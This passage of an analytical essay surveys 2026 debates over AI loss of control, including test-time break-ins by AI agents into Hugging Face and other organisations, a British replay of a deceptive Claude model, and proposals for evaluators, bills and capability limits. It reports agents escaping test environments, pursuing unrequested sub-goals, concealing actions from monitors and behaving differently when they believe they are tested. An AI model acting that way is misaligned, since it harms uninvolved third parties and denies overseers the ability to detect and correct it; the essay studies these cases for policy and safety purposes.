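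Lawson (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Day After 2* about AI companies that were reportedly rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack. He argues that in American debates about cybersecurity, planners have for thirty years repeatedly treated a catastrophe as inevitable, and journalists have then treated the scenario, and serious people's worry about it, as evidence of the threat.

Lawson is right about what an exercise can prove, but Rich Girven, one of the RAND staff behind the series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that leaders need to prepare for AI crises whether they are "bullish or bearish" about the technology. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) compare such preparation with counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where governments also prepare without knowing what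 will happen or when.

How much preparation is worthwhile still depends on probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority, though they accept that there is no hard evidence yet that it could happen. Many sceptics would reject the 5%, but cheap measures can be worth taking at much lower probabilities. Suppose a plan costs $100 million a year and would prevent a tenth of the damage from a loss of control that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. The plan would save $100 billion if the disaster happened, so it is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.1% a year.

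Suppose the same plan would also prevent a tenth of the damage from an ordinary cyberattack that costs $20 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year. That benefit is worth $100 million a year, which covers the plan's cost even if no AI system ever escapes.

Many of the things RAND's players wanted are useful in this way, including backups, secure communications and a list of vulnerable infrastructure. Later exercises in Europe support the point. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The scenario was misuse rather than loss of control, but the officials also lacked a list of weak points and an independent way to assess the model. They spent time debating whether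 they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. RAND helped design these sessions and used the same format, so some of the similarity may come from the method.

Other preparations are harder to justify to a sceptic. Research into a rogue agent's motives, which RAND's players also wanted, is of little use if there are no rogue agents. A system for shutting down large parts of the economy could do great harm in a false alarm, and two of RAND's groups discussed how built-in shutdown switches might affect security and civil rights. Officials weighing measures like these have to consider how likely a loss of control is.

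## The dispute of autumn 2026 after AI agents broke into other companies' systems

The players in RAND's exercise had to imagine AI agents attacking systems that nobody had told them to attack. In the summer of 2026, three companies disclosed that something similar had happened on a far smaller scale during their own security tests. OpenAI's agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found that its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations. Meta confirmed one similar case.

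OpenAI had disclosed its incident by 22 July. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July, and *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported Meta's on 6 August. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) mistakenly puts OpenAI's disclosure in August, since ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) had already placed it in late July.

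In all these cases, people had removed some safeguards to find out what the models could do, and no customer was using the models at the time. Only OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment. The other models already had internet access, in some cases by mistake.

### Partial loss of control or a testing failure?

Jason Hausenloy, of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, told ABC News that everyone should be concerned, because the models were very capable and nobody knew how to make them safe. He asked what chance a rural hospital would have if a company as well secured as Hugging Face couldn't keep them out. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, was also concerned, "but not in a science fiction-y way". In his view, people had given the models an objective and built an insecure test, and the models had found the security hole in it.

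The two men describe the same events but disagree about which part matters. Sundararajan's point that people set the objective is less reassuring than it sounds, because the argument from instrumental convergence also starts with an objective set by people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find data that would help them complete their test, so the break-in was a sub-goal nobody had asked for.

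The incident also fits the theory less well if the theory is taken to predict that each agent will protect itself. According to investigations by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, cited by ABC11, about 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes them as "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". Instrumental convergence can still explain this, because survival is useful to an agent only if its goal depends on it, and the goal may not when hundreds of other agents are working on the same task.

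The missing safeguards are a better reason to call the incidents a testing failure, because they may explain why the models were willing to hack at all. They explain less well why the models attacked organisations unrelated to the test, unless the models thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested that explanation after an incident of its own in late July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 deceived people outside the test and tried to conceal what it had done. The institute replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Confusion about what was real therefore does not fully explain the attacks,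 at least for this model. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

A testing failure can also involve a loss of control. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that the companies hadn't been monitoring their agents in real time, and that she was taken aback by how long they took to detect what the agents were doing. Like the retailer's runaway agent, the incidents probably count as a loss of control under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, at least while they went unnoticed, but not under Bengio and colleagues'.

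### What the incidents do to earlier forecasts and findings

The best crux in the 2023 forecasting experiment was whether testers would find that leading models could copy themselves and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR has now investigated a real incident, but the news reports describe agents that broke into systems, coordinated and concealed their actions, not agents that people were unable to switch off. The incident makes a yes on that question more likely, but it does not count as a yes itself.

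The February 2026 finding that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control mostly still holds, since even Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) still quoted it in mid-September. But one of the observations behind it, that models trying to evade oversight usually failed or got caught, now has less support. ABC News reports that none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed, and that Anthropic found out only by reviewing its tests after OpenAI's announcement.

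By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). That total is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an incident, because an agent trying a password it shouldn't have and an agent breaking into a company could each count as one incident.

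### Coxon resigns and Amodei calls for a slowdown

In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, saying that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. According to Veiga, Coxon put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at 10% and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

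A few days later, on 12 September, his former chief executive agreed that the industry was going too fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up AI development since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

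Amodei puts the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss that large would count as a catastrophe in the MIT survey, and a botnet that nobody could remove would meet both of Bengio and colleagues' conditions. Amodei's argument assumes that misalignment will stay roughly constant as capability grows. The more capable swarm may never exist if developers fix the cause of the incident, but it could be worse than he describes if training for greater capability also makes models more likely to use any available means to finish a task.

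His forecast is also hard to check. It concerns what a swarm "could be capable" of by September 2027 at the latest, so it could be right even if no swarm has done it by then.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the alignment of dangerous ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in informative ways, and he believes that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He proposes three steps:

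- **Embedded evaluators:** every leading company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the same continuing access as employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
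- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors. The other two steps depend on people it doesn't control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants AI's benefits, doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and believes that people can build it safely. He also suggests US laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

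His plan answers only part of Coxon's complaint. Anthropic would still be in the race, though moving more slowly, and it has a commercial reason to prefer rules that also slow its competitors. That motive doesn't make the argument for shared rules wrong, since a company that slowed down alone might only hand the lead to a less careful one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took a similar position that weekend. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI development need not stop, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

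That month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The two judgements are compatible because the first is about systems that don't exist yet. His estimate is at least as high as Coxon's, but he stayed at Anthropic while Coxon left. Safety researchers who agree on the probability of disaster can still choose differently about where to work, because the choice also depends on how much good they think they can do from inside a company and how much their presence helps it move faster.

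### Jackson, Slattery and Das

ABC11 asked three other experts how worried people should be, and they disagreed mainly about whether the summer's events were a step towards something much worse.

Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security at the Institute for Security and Technology, thought they were, because the agents had tried to deceive the people monitoring them and had pursued an intermediate goal outside the limits of the test. She suggested that vague instructions might next lead a swarm to attack hospitals. This could happen without an AI system wanting to harm patients, if people failed to foresee which targets would be useful to it.

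Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the MIT survey, found it credible that AI could escape human control through recursive self-improvement, but saw "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the feedback loop would work.

Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the media gave existential risk far more attention than its likelihood deserved. He had not yet seen a compelling account of how such a disaster could happen. Chips, data centres and high-quality data are scarce, and he saw no plausible way for a rogue model to improve itself until it escaped human control. He found it more plausible that someone would ask an AI system how to make a biological weapon and then release the weapon, so he shared the concern about misuse.

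Das's argument works best against a model that tries to improve itself in secret, since it would have to obtain many scarce chips unnoticed. It works less well against the loop that worries Amodei, which runs openly inside companies that buy the chips for it. There is some evidence that this loop has started despite the shortages. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that METR, which assessed Anthropic in November, found that the company's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI itself. Das could accept this finding and keep his doubts, because AI that improves faster under human direction has not escaped that direction.

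### Harvard's panel on who should evaluate AI

In September, a panel at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society discussed how AI could serve people, and then who should judge whether it does (Simon, 2026, *Who's in charge here?*). One panellist, Avijit Ghosh, works on AI policy at Hugging Face but declined to comment on the attack on his employer.

Ghosh complained that companies publish more and more benchmark results to win public trust. Jeff Dunn, of the Digital Trust Council, added that an evaluation nobody has validated or audited is "just a marketing stunt". Ghosh wanted evaluators to measure AI's effects on people as well as its behaviour, and warned against restricting this work to a short list of approved organisations. If 20 organisations do all the testing, they may miss something that a member of the public would have put in a bug report.

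This would uncover different faults from Amodei's plan to give a few trusted outsiders deep access, so the two need not conflict. Millions of users try things that no evaluator would think of, so public reports are a good way to learn how a released product treats people. But the summer's break-ins happened during tests inside companies or on their behalf, and one of the models involved at OpenAI had not been released. The public could not have reported that model's behaviour, but an evaluator with an employee's access might have.

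An embedded evaluator has a different weakness, because someone who works beside a company's staff every day and needs its continued cooperation may become reluctant to embarrass it. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but bank supervisors are backed by a government, while METR currently relies on a company's promise.

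### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the 2026 safety report, offer a more general reason to doubt that AI will soon escape control. They first set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and contrast this with treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

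They restated the view in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, when the three announced a new research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but trials take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

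The "missing quadrant", on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, is for people who take both seriously. Kapoor and two colleagues want more people in it. They put many heads of AI companies in the quadrant that takes only the potential seriously, because these executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They also put some of the industry's fiercest critics there, who share that expectation and conclude that slowing AI down is the main way to stay safe. The opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

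This view is weaker when applied to loss of control, because bottlenecks mostly slow uses of AI that need somebody's consent. A hospital can refuse to buy an AI system, and a regulator can refuse to license one, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them. Institutional caution may therefore slow passive loss of control much more than it slows an intrusion.

Kapoor and colleagues answer that alignment is only one of the defences society needs. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on every model behaving well or on keeping models away from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Better-secured hospitals and power grids would help against both a criminal with an obedient model and a model that nobody controls. Melanie Mitchell similarly argued in the Munk Debate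 that society has layers of protection, but she trusted the existing layers, while Kapoor and colleagues want to build more.

Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most evaluations use tasks with answers a computer can check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with better models, which could narrow their disagreement with Amodei. The first result does not settle it, because companies could speed up AI research a good deal by automating only the parts that are easy to check, such as writing code, while people still choose the questions.

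Some replies don't engage with the evidence. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. They probably do, but that has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics and counts Narayanan among the responsible ones, makes a better objection. He says their arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than the enthusiasts expect, and that the best of them don't dispute where AI is heading. He adds that none of these arguments is conclusive, so sceptics must accept that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

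His main evidence on speed is the length of the software tasks that leading systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 (a factor of about 3.3 a year) and every three to four months since 2024 (a factor of at least eight a year). The tasks have checkable answers, so they fall on the favourable side of the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, and a 50% success rate is far too low for much real work. Even so, if sceptics and enthusiasts differ mainly about timing, both have reason to want working methods of control, and the sceptics just expect to have more time to find them. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment already held something like this position.

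### Trump, Xi and the Shenzhen talks

Veiga reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping warned in July of the need to keep AI from evading human control. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, US President Donald Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but acknowledged that some regulation was necessary.

At the United Nations later that month, Trump spoke mostly about competition. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes Trump's claim that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha argues that this language and warnings about rogue machines both rest on misleading metaphors that direct public concern to the wrong places. This objection has some force against Trump's slogan but less against concern over the break-ins, because an agent that enters another company's systems without permission is a problem whatever people call it.

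The two governments announced their channel for AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Amodei also mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he says supports industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, she reports, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

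"Human control" means different things in these statements. Xi's warning in July was about AI evading people, which is active loss of control. Bessent described a promise not to hand over certain decisions, which guards against passive loss of control. Two governments could keep that promise and still have an agent escape from one of their companies. The promise is also hard to verify, because an observer can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

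### Three US proposals

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's reporting rules would remain.

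| Proposal | Who is behind it | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

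A rule that applies when a company releases a model would come too late to prevent an intrusion during testing. The SAFE AI Act fits the break-ins better because its evaluators would be present during testing and its liability rule would protect third parties such as Hugging Face.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed it on the day Amodei published his September essay, those measures would have begun in March 2028, six months after the end of the period in which he feared a swarm could take over the internet. People who share his forecast therefore have a reason to want voluntary commitments as well. But those who agree with Kapoor and colleagues about the pace of change may think 18 months is a reasonable time to set up a competent regulator.

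### A limit on capability

The latest proposals came from the companies. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That month, Altman also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that all the leading companies could adopt (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

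Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles for these limits. The limits may loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

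They favour perplexity as a measure of capability because it shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity (about 2.3 in this example), and lower is better for both. Companies calculate this loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

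Loss is an attractive measure because it is a single number that companies already track. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

A limit on loss alone misses everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

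A company could also cheat easily, by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. And although a limit on pretraining is meant to preserve human control, it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

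These objections count against a limit based only on loss, which Pachocki had not proposed. Kaplan acknowledges that Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", with companies waiting at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The disagreement is therefore over what the other measurements should be. Kaplan suggests measuring a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

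The ability to evade monitoring is the most closely related of these to loss of control, but the hardest to measure, because a model that is very good at it might be able to hide how good it is. Overall capability and research speed are easier to track, but a more capable model is not always more dangerous. Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that exceeded it.
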